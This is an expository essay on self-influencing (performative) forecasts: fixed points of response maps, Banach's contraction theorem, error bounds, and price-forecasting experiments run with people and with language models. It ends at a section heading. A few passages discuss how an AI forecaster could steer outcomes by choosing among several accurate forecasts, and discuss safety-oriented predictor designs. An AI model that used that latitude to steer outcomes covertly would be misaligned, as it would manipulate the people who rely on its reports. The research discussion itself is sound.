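# When a forecast that influences its own outcome has only one accurate value

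## Forecasts that change what they predict

A public forecast can alter the event it describes. Economic forecasts move market prices, election forecasts affect how many people vote, and climate forecasts shape policies that affect later weather (Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). Machine learning researchers call such forecasts performative. They can make the predicted outcome more likely or less likely, and *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an example of each. When a video platform's model predicts that a visitor will like a video, the platform displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to that road and fill it.

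In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later one of the founders of game theory, thought this made accurate economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that made it wrong. He thought forecasts of natural events did not have this problem. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the distinction between private and public predictions, which was central to the later debate, to *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954). A private prediction stays with the forecaster and has no effect on events, while a public one can change them, so it is accurate only if it is still right after people have heard it and reacted.

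### The response map

Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability p that an event will happen. The response map f gives the true probability of the event, f(p), once p has been announced. If a newspaper puts the chance of a strike at 0.30, and its readers' reactions leave the true chance at 0.25, then f(0.30) = 0.25 and the forecast was five percentage points too high. The map is hard to observe because it has a value for every forecast the newspaper could have printed, but we only see the response to the one it did print.

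A forecast p* is self-consistent if it is accurate after people react to it, so that f(p*) = p*. Such a value is a fixed point of f.

Weather is the simplest case because announcing a forecast doesn't affect whether it rains. If the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7, then f(p) = 0.7 for every announced p, and the only accurate announcement is 0.7. Private and public predictions are therefore the same, so weather forecasters can ignore the possibility that a forecast changes its own outcome, at least over a few days.

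The graph of f has the announced forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting true probability on the vertical axis. Both run from 0 to 1, so the graph lies inside a square. A forecast is accurate exactly where the graph meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, because the two values are equal there. The event is more likely than announced where the graph lies above the diagonal, and less likely where it lies below. The weather forecast gives a horizontal line at height 0.7, which meets the diagonal once.

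Influence is the slope of this graph, or how much the outcome changes per unit of change in the forecast. The weather forecast has an influence of zero. With an influence of 0.5, raising the forecast by ten points raises the true probability by five points. A self-negating forecast, like the one for traffic, has a negative influence because announcing a higher risk lowers the actual risk.

A forecast can be accurate even when publishing it makes the predicted event less likely. Suppose a road jams on 90 percent of Friday evenings if nobody reacts to a forecast. This probability without any reaction is the baseline, b. Suppose also that every ten points of published risk keep enough drivers away to cut the true risk by five points, so that f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p. A service that publishes the baseline of 0.9 will see jams on only 45 percent of Fridays. If it then publishes 0.45, some drivers come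 back and the risk rises to 0.675. But if it publishes 0.6, the risk is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and the forecast is accurate. Morgenstern was right that publishing the private prediction would make it wrong, but a different number can still be accurate when published.

Reporting the baseline, even labelled as such, does not give readers the probability they need, because once they have seen it they are no longer in the situation it describes. A driver deciding about this Friday needs the risk on a Friday when other drivers have also read the forecast. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) defends self-consistency on similar grounds. It argues that if the gap between p and f(p) can be of any size, the true probability may be far above or below the reported one, and nobody can base a decision on the report. Some designers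 of AI predictors favour reporting the baseline because it removes the feedback from the question, a proposal that *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) considers.

### A bank run with three accurate forecasts

The weather and the road each have one accurate forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a case with several. A newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast when they decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run, given the forecast p, is

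f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Everything after the first p is the gap between forecast and outcome. The forecast is accurate when that gap is zero, and substitution confirms that this happens at three values:

- f(0.1) = 0.1 − 1.5 × 0 × (−0.5) × (−0.8) = 0.1
- f(0.6) = 0.6 − 1.5 × 0.5 × 0 × (−0.3) = 0.6
- f(0.9) = 0.9 − 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0 = 0.9

There are no others, since the product vanishes only if one of its three brackets does. Some neighbouring values show what happens in between.

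| Announced probability of a run | True probability after the announcement | Position of the graph |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | above the diagonal |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | on the diagonal |
| 0.3 | 0.246 | below |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | on the diagonal |
| 0.8 | 0.821 | above |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | on the diagonal |
| 1 | 0.946 | below |

The graph crosses the diagonal three times and stays close to it throughout. Depositors in this example respond strongly to the newspaper's forecast. When the forecast rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the true probability rises by even more, from 0.246 to 0.821. The formula was made up to produce three crossings. It proves that several accurate forecasts are possible, but it is not evidence about how real depositors behave.

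Grunberg and Modigliani, and Herbert Simon in a paper published the same year on election forecasts, showed that at least one accurate forecast always exists if the response map is continuous. The map's graph starts on the left edge of the square, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it, so an unbroken line must meet the diagonal somewhere.

That argument depends on continuity. Schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) cites evidence from public schools in Wisconsin that the actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff. Suppose a student graduates with probability 0.6 if helped and 0.4 otherwise, and the school helps everyone with a forecast below 0.5. A forecast of 0.4 brings help, which raises the chance to 0.6. A forecast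 of 0.6 brings no help, so the chance is 0.4. No single forecast is accurate, because the graph jumps across the diagonal without touching it. Perdomo partly solved this problem by showing that a forecaster who may randomise between forecasts can always be right on average, even when the response jumps, and can find such a rule efficiently, which the 1954 papers had not shown how to do. When the forecaster publishes a single number and the response has no jumps, an accurate forecast always exists, and the remaining question is how many there are.

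### What accuracy leaves undecided

When a forecast has more than one accurate value, the forecaster can influence the outcome by choosing which one to announce. Suppose that a hundred banks respond to forecasts as in the formula above, each independently of the others. If a newspaper announces 0.1 for every bank, there will be about ten runs, and if it announces 0.9, there will be about ninety. Both forecasts are accurate, in that runs happen about as often as announced, and both can be made with the same banks and the same information. Comparing the forecasts with the outcomes could not show that the newspaper had done anything wrong in either case, although about eighty runs depended on which number it printed.

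Requiring a forecast to be accurate determines what to report only if there is one accurate value. If there are several, the requirement only narrows the options, and the forecaster needs another criterion to choose among them. Heitzig gives the example of a founder who asks an AI system how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that investors will also read the answer. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be accurate if announced, though 0.8 only precariously. Heitzig writes that "choosing among them is an act". Whichever value the system reports, it makes a decision about her company on grounds that were not in her question.

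When several forecasts would be accurate, which one the forecaster reports can depend on how people build and reward it. Oesterheld and colleagues describe procedures in which a forecaster repeatedly revises its report to match the outcome that the previous report produced, so the starting point determines where it ends up. In the bank example, a first forecast of 0.5 leads down towards 0.1, while a first forecast of 0.7 leads up towards 0.9. The reward may also determine the choice. A forecaster penalized by its squared error expects a penalty of p(1 − p) at an accurate forecast p, which is 0.09 at either 0.1 or 0.9 and 0.24 at 0.6. This gives it a reason to avoid 0.6, even though all three reports are honest.

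Designers can also decide in advance how the forecast will be chosen. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose an AI predictor whose training never rewards it for the effects of its forecasts. They require a released forecast to be self-consistent. If several forecasts are, the code around the predictor selects one by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as safety. If none is, the code can release a forecast that is as close to self-consistent as possible. Heitzig prefers to remove the choice by having the system report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed mathematical rule, which gives the founder a less definite answer. Both proposals add a rule because accuracy alone does not determine what to report, and each has a drawback that would disappear if only one forecast were accurate.

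It is less clear how often the problem arises. Heitzig writes that the self-consistency condition usually has several solutions, but gives no count of real cases, and the claim seems too strong in general. The road above has only one accurate forecast, even though drivers react to it considerably. The road and the bank differ in how strongly people react to the forecast. If the outcome always moves by less than the forecast does, exactly one forecast is accurate. Many forecasts today plausibly meet that condition, because few people read them or because readers have other information.

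In Grunberg and Modigliani's 1954 theory, the response map, which gives the outcome that follows each possible forecast, depends on how far people believe the forecaster. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that in their model of a commodity market, a fully believed forecast leads to a different price than a partly believed one. A forecaster therefore has to know the degree of belief to find the accurate forecast.

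There is some evidence that people let predictions guide them in this way. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports experiments in which AI predictions about people's behaviour shifted what they expected to do towards the predictions. The effect appeared both in hypothetical scenarios and with real money at stake, and it was even stronger when the predictions came from a human expert. These experiments concern what individuals expect to do, so they don't directly measure the slope of a response map for a bank run or an election. But they suggest that influence comes more from perceived authority than from technical sophistication, and a forecaster with a good record tends to gain authority.

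As more people listen to a forecaster, accuracy could stop determining what the forecaster reports. This depends on how weak a forecast's influence must be for only one forecast to be accurate, and on whether the influence stays that weak as trust in the forecaster grows.

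## Why weak influence leaves exactly one accurate forecast

The Lipschitz constant, L, measures how strongly a forecast can influence its outcome. It is the largest ratio, over all pairs of different forecasts p and q, of the difference between their outcomes, |f(p) − f(q)|, to the difference between the forecasts, |p − q|. If the graph of f is smooth, L is the size of its steepest slope, whether the graph is rising or falling there.

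The weather forecast has L = 0. The road, whose graph has a slope of −0.5, has L = 0.5. In the bank example, raising the forecast from 0.3 to 0.8 raises the true probability of a run by 0.575, so L is at least 0.575/0.5 = 1.15. The student whose school gives extra help when the forecast is below 0.5 has no finite L. Forecasts of 0.499 and 0.5 are 0.001 apart but lead to outcomes 0.2 apart, a ratio of 200, and pairs closer to the cutoff on either side give ratios that grow without limit.

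A response map with L below 1 is a contraction, because it brings any two forecasts closer together. In 1922 Stefan Banach proved that a contraction has exactly one fixed point. *The Contraction Mapping Principle and Some Applications* (Brooks and Schmitt, 2009) credits Renato Caccioppoli with extending the result to any complete metric space, which is a set with a measure of distance and no missing limits. Oesterheld and colleagues apply the result to forecasts.

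For the probability of a single event, the theorem applies if f turns every forecast between 0 and 1 into a probability between 0 and 1, and L is below 1. Exactly one forecast p* is then accurate. A forecaster can find p* by starting from any forecast in that range and repeatedly replacing it with the probability it would produce.

### Why there cannot be two

Suppose that p* and q* are both accurate. Each equals its own outcome, so the distance between the two forecasts is also the distance between their outcomes, and L limits how large that can be:

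|p* − q*| = |f(p*) − f(q*)| ≤ L|p* − q*|

If p* and q* were different, we could divide both sides by the distance between them and get 1 ≤ L, but L is below 1. With L = 0.5, for example, 0.3 and 0.7 cannot both be accurate, because the outcome would have to move by 0.4 between them and it can move by at most 0.2.

The graph shows this too. Accurate forecasts lie on the diagonal, so between any two of them the graph must rise with an average slope of 1. The bank's graph does so between 0.1 and 0.6, and again between 0.6 and 0.9. A graph that is always less steep than the diagonal can meet it at most once.

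### Why there is at least one

A map with a finite L has no jumps, so the 1954 argument already guarantees an accurate forecast for a single event. Banach's proof also provides a way to find the accurate forecast by constructing it step by step.

Start from any forecast p₀ and revise it to p₁ = f(p₀), then to p₂ = f(p₁), and so on. *A Beginner-Friendly Note on Maximal Monotone Operators* (2025) sets out the standard proof that these revisions settle down. Each revision is at most L times as large as the one before, since f shrinks the distance between successive forecasts by at least that factor. After n revisions the next one is therefore no larger than Lⁿ|p₁ − p₀|. Adding up all the revisions still to come gives a geometric series:

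(Lⁿ + Lⁿ⁺¹ + Lⁿ⁺² + …)|p₁ − p₀| = Lⁿ|p₁ − p₀|/(1 − L)

This total shrinks to zero as n grows, so late forecasts are all very close to one another. This makes the forecasts a Cauchy sequence. A set is complete if every Cauchy sequence in it has a limit in the set. The real numbers are complete, and as Brooks and Schmitt note, so is any closed subset of a complete space. The interval from 0 to 1 is closed because it includes its endpoints, so the forecasts approach some limit p* between 0 and 1.

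We still need to show that p* is accurate. The forecasts pₙ approach p*, and |f(pₙ) − f(p*)| ≤ L|pₙ − p*|, so the outcomes f(pₙ) approach f(p*). Each outcome f(pₙ) is also the next forecast, pₙ₊₁, so the outcomes approach p* too. A sequence can't approach two different limits, so f(p*) = p*.

The proof of uniqueness used only L < 1. The proof of existence also needs the set of allowed forecasts to be complete, and without completeness there may be no accurate forecast. Suppose the true risk of some event is always half the announced risk, so that f(p) = 0.5p, and the forecaster has a policy of never announcing zero. Starting from 0.8, the revisions are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and so on. They approach zero, which is the only accurate forecast, so the policy leaves the forecaster with no accurate forecast to announce.

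The other assumption is that f always produces a forecast the forecaster could announce, so the revisions can continue. A newspaper that prints only whole percentages violates this assumption. If f(p) = 0.2025 + 0.5p, the accurate forecast is 40.5 percent, but the newspaper has to print 40 or 41. The error is small here, since printing 40 leads to a true probability of 40.25 percent.

### How fast the revisions close in

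Suppose a newspaper forecasts the risk that a town's petrol stations will run dry over a holiday weekend. The baseline risk is 0.2, and each ten-point increase in the published risk makes enough drivers fill up early that the true risk rises by five points. If the newspaper publishes p, the true risk is therefore f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. An accurate forecast has to satisfy p = 0.2 + 0.5p, which gives p* = 0.4.

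The newspaper could also reach the accurate forecast by revising its forecast. The table starts from a forecast of 0.9 and includes the earlier road example, with f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p and p* = 0.6, for comparison.

| Revisions made | Petrol forecast | Distance from 0.4 | Road forecast | Distance from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 0.675 | 0.075 |
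| 3 | 0.4625 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.0375 |
| 4 | 0.43125 | 0.03125 | 0.61875 | 0.01875 |

Both distances halve each time. The petrol forecasts approach the accurate value from one side because the outcome moves in the same direction as the forecast, while the road forecasts alternate between too high and too low.

In general, the distance from p* after n revisions is at most Lⁿ times the starting distance, a bound that the textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) includes in its statement of the theorem. If a forecaster starts 0.5 away, the bound guarantees that they will be within 0.01 after 6 revisions if L is 0.5, but only after 38 if L is 0.9 and 390 if L is 0.99. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that the number of revisions needed grows roughly like 1/(1 − L) as L approaches the threshold of 1.

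A forecaster who knows the response map can make all these revisions privately and publish only the last one. One who doesn't know it has to publish a forecast, see how often the event happens, and revise. This is possible for a road that might jam on any given Friday, but not for a bank that might fail once. The observed frequency also has sampling error. If the true risk of a jam is 0.6, the frequency over a hundred Fridays will typically be off by about five percentage points.

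Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) give a rule that covers such errors in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, which uses Banach's theorem to study learning systems that retrain on data they jointly influence. If each revision misses its target by at most η, the new distance from p* is at most L times the old distance, plus η. Each revision also shrinks the effect of earlier errors by a factor of L, so in the long run the total is at most η + Lη + L²η + …, or η/(1 − L). With L = 0.5 and errors of up to five points per revision, the forecast no longer settles on an exact value, but it ends up within about ten points of p*.

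### Two bounds for practical use

A forecaster usually doesn't know p*. But after publishing p and observing how often the event happens, they have an estimate of the gap |p − f(p)|. Given an upper limit on L, this is enough to say how far away p* can be. The distance from p to p* is at most the distance from p to f(p) plus the distance from f(p) to p*. Since p* = f(p*), the second part is at most L|p − p*|, so

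|p − p*| ≤ |p − f(p)| + L|p − p*|

Moving the last term to the left and dividing by 1 − L gives the error bound:

|p − p*| ≤ |p − f(p)|/(1 − L)

Oesterheld and colleagues derive this as a step towards limiting how far a forecaster's best-scoring report can be from the accurate one. For the petrol forecast of 0.9, the gap is 0.25 and the bound is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, which equals the distance to the accurate forecast of 0.4. For the road forecast of 0.9, the gap is 0.45 and the bound is 0.9, three times the actual distance of 0.3. The road bound is larger than the distance because it has to allow for outcomes that move in the same direction as the forecast, while the road outcome moves in the opposite direction.

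The same reasoning gives a lower limit on the distance to p*. The gap can be at most 1 + L times that distance, so the distance is at least |p − f(p)|/(1 + L). In the newspaper example, the published chance of a strike is 0.30 and the true chance, after readers react, is 0.25. If L is at most 0.5, the accurate forecast is between about 0.033 and 0.1 away from 0.30. It must be lower than 0.30, because the graph is below the diagonal at 0.30 and starts at or above it on the left. The newspaper can therefore use one published forecast and a limit on L to conclude that the accurate forecast is between 0.20 and about 0.27.

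The error bound also shows when to stop revising. *Cauchy's Equations and Ulam's Problem* (2014) lists a version for repeated revision, in which the distance from the current forecast to p* is at most the size of the next revision divided by 1 − L. With L = 0.5, a forecaster who wants to be within one percentage point of p* can stop once the next revision would be half a point or less.

The second bound concerns changes in the response map itself. Suppose that people start to react differently, or that the baseline changes, so that the old map f becomes a new map g. Suppose also that the two never differ by more than d, and that L is below 1 for both. Let p* be the old accurate forecast and q* the new one. If the forecaster keeps announcing p*, the outcome is now g(p*), which is at most d away from f(p*) = p*. Applying the error bound to the new map gives

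|p* − q*| ≤ |p* − g(p*)|/(1 − L) ≤ d/(1 − L)

*On U-startpoints and U-fixed points in quasi-uniform spaces* (2026) proves a more general version, in which the distance from one point to another may differ from the distance back, and describes the ordinary version as familiar.

If a delivery problem raises the baseline risk in the petrol example from 0.2 to 0.25, the accurate forecast rises from 0.4 to 0.5, twice the increase in the baseline. Raising the forecast by the original five points makes more drivers fill up, which adds 2.5 points to the risk. Adding those 2.5 points to the forecast raises the risk by another 1.25, and so on, for a total increase of ten points. This is the original increase multiplied by 1/(1 − L), which is 2 when L is 0.5 and 10 when L is 0.9. In the road example, the reactions partly cancel the change, so raising the baseline from 0.9 to 0.95 raises the accurate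 forecast only from 0.6 to about 0.633.

The second bound also applies to a forecaster who has misjudged how people react. If their estimate of the response map is wrong by at most d, and L is below 1 for both the estimate and the real map, the forecast they calculate is within d/(1 − L) of the accurate one.

### What happens when L equals 1

Both bounds divide by 1 − L, so they are undefined when L = 1. The proof of uniqueness also fails there, because its inequality becomes |p* − q*| ≤ |p* − q*|, which is true of any two numbers.

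The simplest example is f(p) = p, where the true probability always equals whatever the forecaster announces. Every forecast is accurate, so revising one to match the true probability doesn't change it. Oesterheld and colleagues use this map as the limit of a family in which the true probability is a weighted average of the announced forecast and a fixed value p*. If p* has a weight of 1 percent, L is 0.99 and p* is the only accurate forecast. Reducing that weight to zero makes every forecast from 0 to 1 accurate, although it never changes the true probability for a given forecast by more than one percentage point.

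When L = 1, a probability still has at least one accurate forecast because it must stay between 0 and 1, but a price has no upper limit and may have none. Suppose buyers always pay one pound more than the published forecast, so that f(p) = p + 1. The graph runs parallel to the diagonal and never meets it, and each revision adds another pound. In 2020, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, gave a family of examples that approaches this case. The outcome is 1 plus a fraction ε of the forecast, so the accurate forecast is 1/(1 − ε). This is 2 when ε is 0.5 and 100 when ε is 0.99, but there is no accurate forecast when ε is 1.

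Revision may also never reach the only accurate forecast. If f(p) = 1 − p, only 0.5 is accurate, but a forecaster who starts at 0.9 revises to 0.1, then back to 0.9, and so on forever.

### One accurate forecast without a contraction

The map f(p) = 1 − p has only one accurate forecast even though its L is not below 1, so the condition in Banach's theorem is sufficient but not necessary. Oesterheld and colleagues use a much steeper example in one of their proofs. The event is certain if the forecast is 0.3 or lower and impossible if it is 0.4 or higher. Between those values, the true probability falls linearly from 1 to 0. L is 10, but the only accurate forecast is 4/11, or about 0.364. The graph never rises, so it can cross the diagonal only once.

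Repeatedly revising a forecast to match the last outcome will miss the accurate forecast, 4/11, unless the first forecast happens to be 4/11. For example, a first forecast of 0.35 leads to 0.5, then to 0, then to 1, after which the revisions alternate between 0 and 1. Someone who knows how the outcome depends on the forecast can solve for 4/11 directly.

A forecaster therefore can't tell from an L of 1 or more how many forecasts are accurate. The bank has three accurate forecasts and this map has one, and the difference is that the bank's graph is steep where it rises. Weaker conditions for uniqueness limit only how fast the graph rises, but they don't guarantee that revision will find the accurate forecast.

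## Nearly accurate forecasts just below the threshold

When L is below 1, only one forecast is exactly accurate. But in practice, people judge a forecast by whether it comes close to the outcome, and as L approaches 1, very different forecasts can all do so.

Suppose the graph of the response map is a straight line with slope s. Moving the forecast some distance away from p* moves the outcome by s times that distance, so the gap between forecast and outcome is

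|p − f(p)| = (1 − s)|p − p*|

If people accept any forecast that misses by at most 0.02, they accept every forecast within 0.02/(1 − s) of p*.

| Slope | Acceptable distance from p* |
|---|---|
| −0.95 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.4 |
| 0.98 | 1 |

At a slope of 0.98, every forecast from 0 to 1 is acceptable. For curved graphs, the error bound gives the same kind of limit, with L in place of s.

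Suppose that the chance of a run on a bank is f(p) = 0.025 + 0.95p, so that 0.5 is the only accurate forecast. If a newspaper announces 0.1, the true chance is 0.12, and if it announces 0.9, the true chance is 0.88. Across a hundred such banks, the newspaper can cause about 12 runs or about 88 with forecasts that are only two percentage points off. The earlier bank, with three accurate forecasts, allowed about 10 or 90, so having only one accurate forecast hardly reduces the newspaper's power over the outcome. Readers would also struggle to notice the error, because they would need to observe about a thousand banks to distinguish 0.88 from 0.9 with reasonable confidence.

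A forecaster who knows the slope, perhaps from randomising the forecasts they publish, can calculate p* from the size of the miss. But at a slope of 0.95 the calculation multiplies the miss by 20, so a one-point error in measuring the miss becomes a 20-point error in p*.

### Markets where forecasts set the price

Economists have studied this situation in learning-to-forecast experiments. Participants predict a price, a computer calculates the actual price from their predictions, and the experimenters pay them for accuracy. *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2009) compared markets that differed only in the sign of the slope. Their earlier paper, *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (2004), describes the experiment more fully.

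The experiment had 78 participants, mostly students, in thirteen groups of six. Each group forecast prices for 50 periods. In seven groups, the price was

60 + (20/21) × (average forecast − 60)

plus a small random shock, typically about half a unit. This represents a market for shares, where traders who expect a higher price buy more and push the price up. The other six groups had a slope of −20/21, as in a market for crops, where producers who expect a higher price grow more and push it down. L is 20/21, or about 0.95, in both cases, and 60 is the only accurate price. Participants saw past prices and their own past forecasts, but not the formula or anyone else's forecasts.

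With the negative slope, prices swung widely for a few periods and then settled close to 60, in most groups well before the tenth period. With the positive slope, participants agreed with one another sooner, but on the wrong price. Most were forecasting within five percent of the market price by the fourth period, while in the negative markets this took until the eighth. Yet the price usually moved slowly above and below 60, and in two groups it stayed mostly above. Most of these swings seemed to shrink over time, so the positive markets might have reached 60 eventually. Participants in both kinds of market earned close to the maximum.

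The payment rule helps explain the difference. A perfect forecast earned half a euro, and the payment fell with the square of the error, reaching zero at an error of 7. If all six participants in a positive market forecast 81, the price is about 80. Their forecast is 21 units above the accurate value of 60 but misses the realised price by only 1, which costs them about two percent of the maximum payment. If all six forecast 81 in a negative market, the price is about 40 and they earn nothing. A shared forecast earns something in a positive market if it is within 147 units of 60, but in a negative market it has to be within about 3.6 units.

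Hommes (2013), in *Reflexivity, expectations feedback and almost self-fulfilling equilibria*, points out that with a positive slope this close to 1, every price is "almost self-fulfilling". A participant also has little reason to abandon such a price alone. If five participants forecast 81 and the sixth forecasts 60, the one price that would be accurate if all six forecast it, the actual price is about 76.7, so the sixth misses by almost 17 and earns nothing. A single public forecaster could change the whole forecast at once, but it would have just as little evidence that it should.

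L is the same in both markets, so it can't explain why the negative markets settled faster. If everyone simply repeated the last price, the distance from 60 would shrink by a factor of 20/21 each period in either market, and would take about 14 periods to halve. In the negative markets, repeating the last price cost participants money immediately, so they tried other forecasts and the price converged faster than this. In the positive markets, repeating the last price paid well from the second period, and participants went on to extrapolate trends, which carried the price past 60.

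### Lowering the positive slope

Sonnemans and Tuinstra (2008), in *Positive expectations feedback experiments and number guessing games*, asked why prices in these markets failed to settle when players of a similar game reach its equilibrium within four or five rounds. In that game, the player who guesses closest to some fraction of the average guess, typically two thirds, wins. The game therefore has a lower slope than the markets, but it also differs in how players are rewarded and what they know.

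They kept the slope at 20/21 and first paid only the most accurate participant in each period, then also told participants the exact price formula. Prices did not settle at 60 in either case. Finally, they lowered the slope to 2/3, kept the formula public and went back to paying everyone for accuracy. All six groups quickly reached 60. The change in payment is unlikely to explain this, since Heemeijer and colleagues had also paid everyone for accuracy and their positive markets did not settle quickly.

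Participants' forecast errors did not differ significantly between the markets with a slope of 2/3 and the steeper ones when the researchers excluded the periods after someone entered an absurdly high forecast. No one could have told from the errors alone which groups had found the accurate price.

Bao and Hommes (2015), in *When Speculators Meet Constructors*, tested a slope in between. Their participants forecast house prices, and the researchers lowered the slope by adding builders, who build more when they expect higher prices. The accurate price was again 60. In the table, a market is settled if its price came within 3 units of 60 and stayed there.

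| Slope | Markets | Settled at 60 | Median of the markets' average distances from 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4 | 0 | 45% |
| 0.86 | 5 | 0 | 23% |
| 0.71 | 6 | 6 | 5% |

Even at a slope of 0.71, the markets took between 27 and 42 periods to settle. Bao and Hommes suggest that prices converge only if the slope is no more than about 0.7. That seems too precise, since they tested nothing between 0.71 and 0.86. Sonnemans and Tuinstra also cite a guessing game with a slope of 0.9 whose results resembled those of other guessing games. The limit probably also depends on how heavily the payment rule penalises small errors. But the experiments suggest that forecasters can fail to settle on the only accurate value even when the slope is well below 1.

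Larger groups do not seem to solve the problem. Bao, Hennequin and colleagues ran seven markets with 21 to 32 participants each and saw large bubbles in six of them, because individual errors did not cancel out. The problem also does not come from asking people only for forecasts. Bao, Hommes and Makarewicz found in *Bubble Formation and (In)efficient Markets in Learning-to-Forecast and Optimise Experiments* that prices strayed further when participants chose how much to buy or sell.

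### Language models as forecasters

Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, repeated the market experiments of Heemeijer and colleagues with two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they queried in early 2024. Six copies of a model forecast the price for 50 periods, with instructions close to those the students had received. Each copy saw all past prices and its own past forecasts. Each could also see some of its earlier responses, including the reasoning, and the researchers varied how many.

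The contrast between the two kinds of market reappeared when the models could see three earlier responses and the researchers set the randomness of their output high. In the negative markets, GPT-4 reached 60 in about 10 to 15 periods and GPT-3.5 in about 25, compared with about 10 for people. In the positive markets, GPT-3.5 produced large, slow swings and did not settle, while GPT-4 quickly settled slightly above 60. Such a small error can easily persist because, if all six copies forecast 65, the price is about 64.8, and the miss is smaller than the typical random shock.

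Like people, the models also followed trends in the positive markets but not in the negative ones. However, they were more alike than the students were, and GPT-4 was sensitive to the set-up, failing to settle in either kind of market when it could see only one earlier response. In one positive market, GPT-3.5's forecasts pushed the price up until period 39, when one copy lowered its forecast by 2.5 units. That copy still predicted a rise in its written reasoning, so the researchers attribute the change to randomness in the output. The pull towards 60 is so weak in these markets that a random change like this can determine when a trend ends.

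### Rising prices that confirm themselves

In an experiment that Hommes and colleagues published in 2008, today's price depends on forecasts of tomorrow's price:

today's price = (average forecast of tomorrow's price + 3)/1.05

The 3 is the average dividend on a share, and the 1.05 reflects the five percent interest investors could earn elsewhere. The slope is again 20/21, and 60 is the only constant price that comes true when everyone forecasts it. But forecasts of a rising price can also come true. If everyone forecasts 81 for tomorrow, today's price is (81 + 3)/1.05 = 80. If everyone then forecasts 82.05 for the day after, tomorrow's price is 81, as forecast. The distance from 60 grows by five percent each day, and every forecast is exactly right. Such a path can start from any price above 60.

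This does not contradict Banach's theorem. In the earlier examples, a forecast determined the outcome it was about. Here, the forecast of tomorrow's price determines today's price, and whether it comes true depends on the next forecast. A whole path of prices therefore has to be accurate, and there are many such paths if prices can grow without limit.

A known cap on forecasts would rule out the rising paths. If no forecast can exceed 1,000, today's price can be at most (1,000 + 3)/1.05, or about 955. Tomorrow's price has the same limit, so an accurate forecast can't exceed 955, which limits today's price to about 913. Repeating the argument brings the limit down to 60. The experiment did have a cap of 1,000, but participants learned of it only if they tried to exceed it, so until then forecasts on a rising path could keep coming true.

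Five of the six human markets produced a bubble, with prices above 300 for at least three periods. In four of these, the price's distance from 60 grew significantly faster than five percent per period, so participants were not following a self-confirming path. Under the formula, their average forecast always puts tomorrow's price exactly 1.05 times as far from 60 as today's, so it was too low while the distance grew faster than that. *Super-exponential bubbles in lab experiments* (Hüsler, Sornette and Hommes, 2012) also reports that laboratory bubbles tend to grow faster than exponentially, as traders keep raising expectations that are already too optimistic.

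*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) repeated this market with 15 language models, again using six copies of one model at a time. Five models produced bubbles. Three others, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash, forecast 60 or very close to it throughout. The remaining seven produced no bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased. The table compares people with the five models that produced bubbles.

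| Forecasters | Markets with a bubble | Periods from start to peak | Periods for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 of 6 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 of 20 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| OLMO-Think | 17 of 17 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| o3-mini | 6 of 6 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| o3 | 6 of 6 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 of 15 | 12.7 | 12.3 |

The models' bubbles grew faster than people's and, except for o3's, took longer to collapse. Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles come from models capable enough to extrapolate accelerating growth but not capable enough to settle on 60, which anyone can calculate by dividing the dividend of 3 by the interest rate of 0.05. Qwen3-14B stopped producing bubbles when they turned off its reasoning mode, which supports the first part of this explanation. Training data may have helped the three models that stayed near 60, since all of them showed signs that theirs had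 included the original experiment or its results. Qwen3-14B, whose results were among the closest to people's, showed no such signs.

The researchers also ran a market with six different models 50 times. On their own, two of the models produced bubbles, two kept the price near 60, and two did neither. Together, they produced a bubble in about half of the runs, sometimes after a long calm period, while in 30 percent the price stayed close to 60 throughout. Only the random seed changed between runs, so chance determined whether the market stayed near its accurate constant price.

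Adding a model that can find the accurate price does not necessarily move the other models' forecasts back to that price. Saxena and colleagues put one copy of Gemini-3-Flash in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Gemini first forecast 60, but this earned few points, so it switched to predicting what the others would forecast. It averaged 536 points per period out of a possible 1,300, while the Qwen copies averaged 388. The bubbles also rose and collapsed slightly faster than in markets with six copies of Qwen3-14B.

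## How many forecasts are accurate when influence exceeds one

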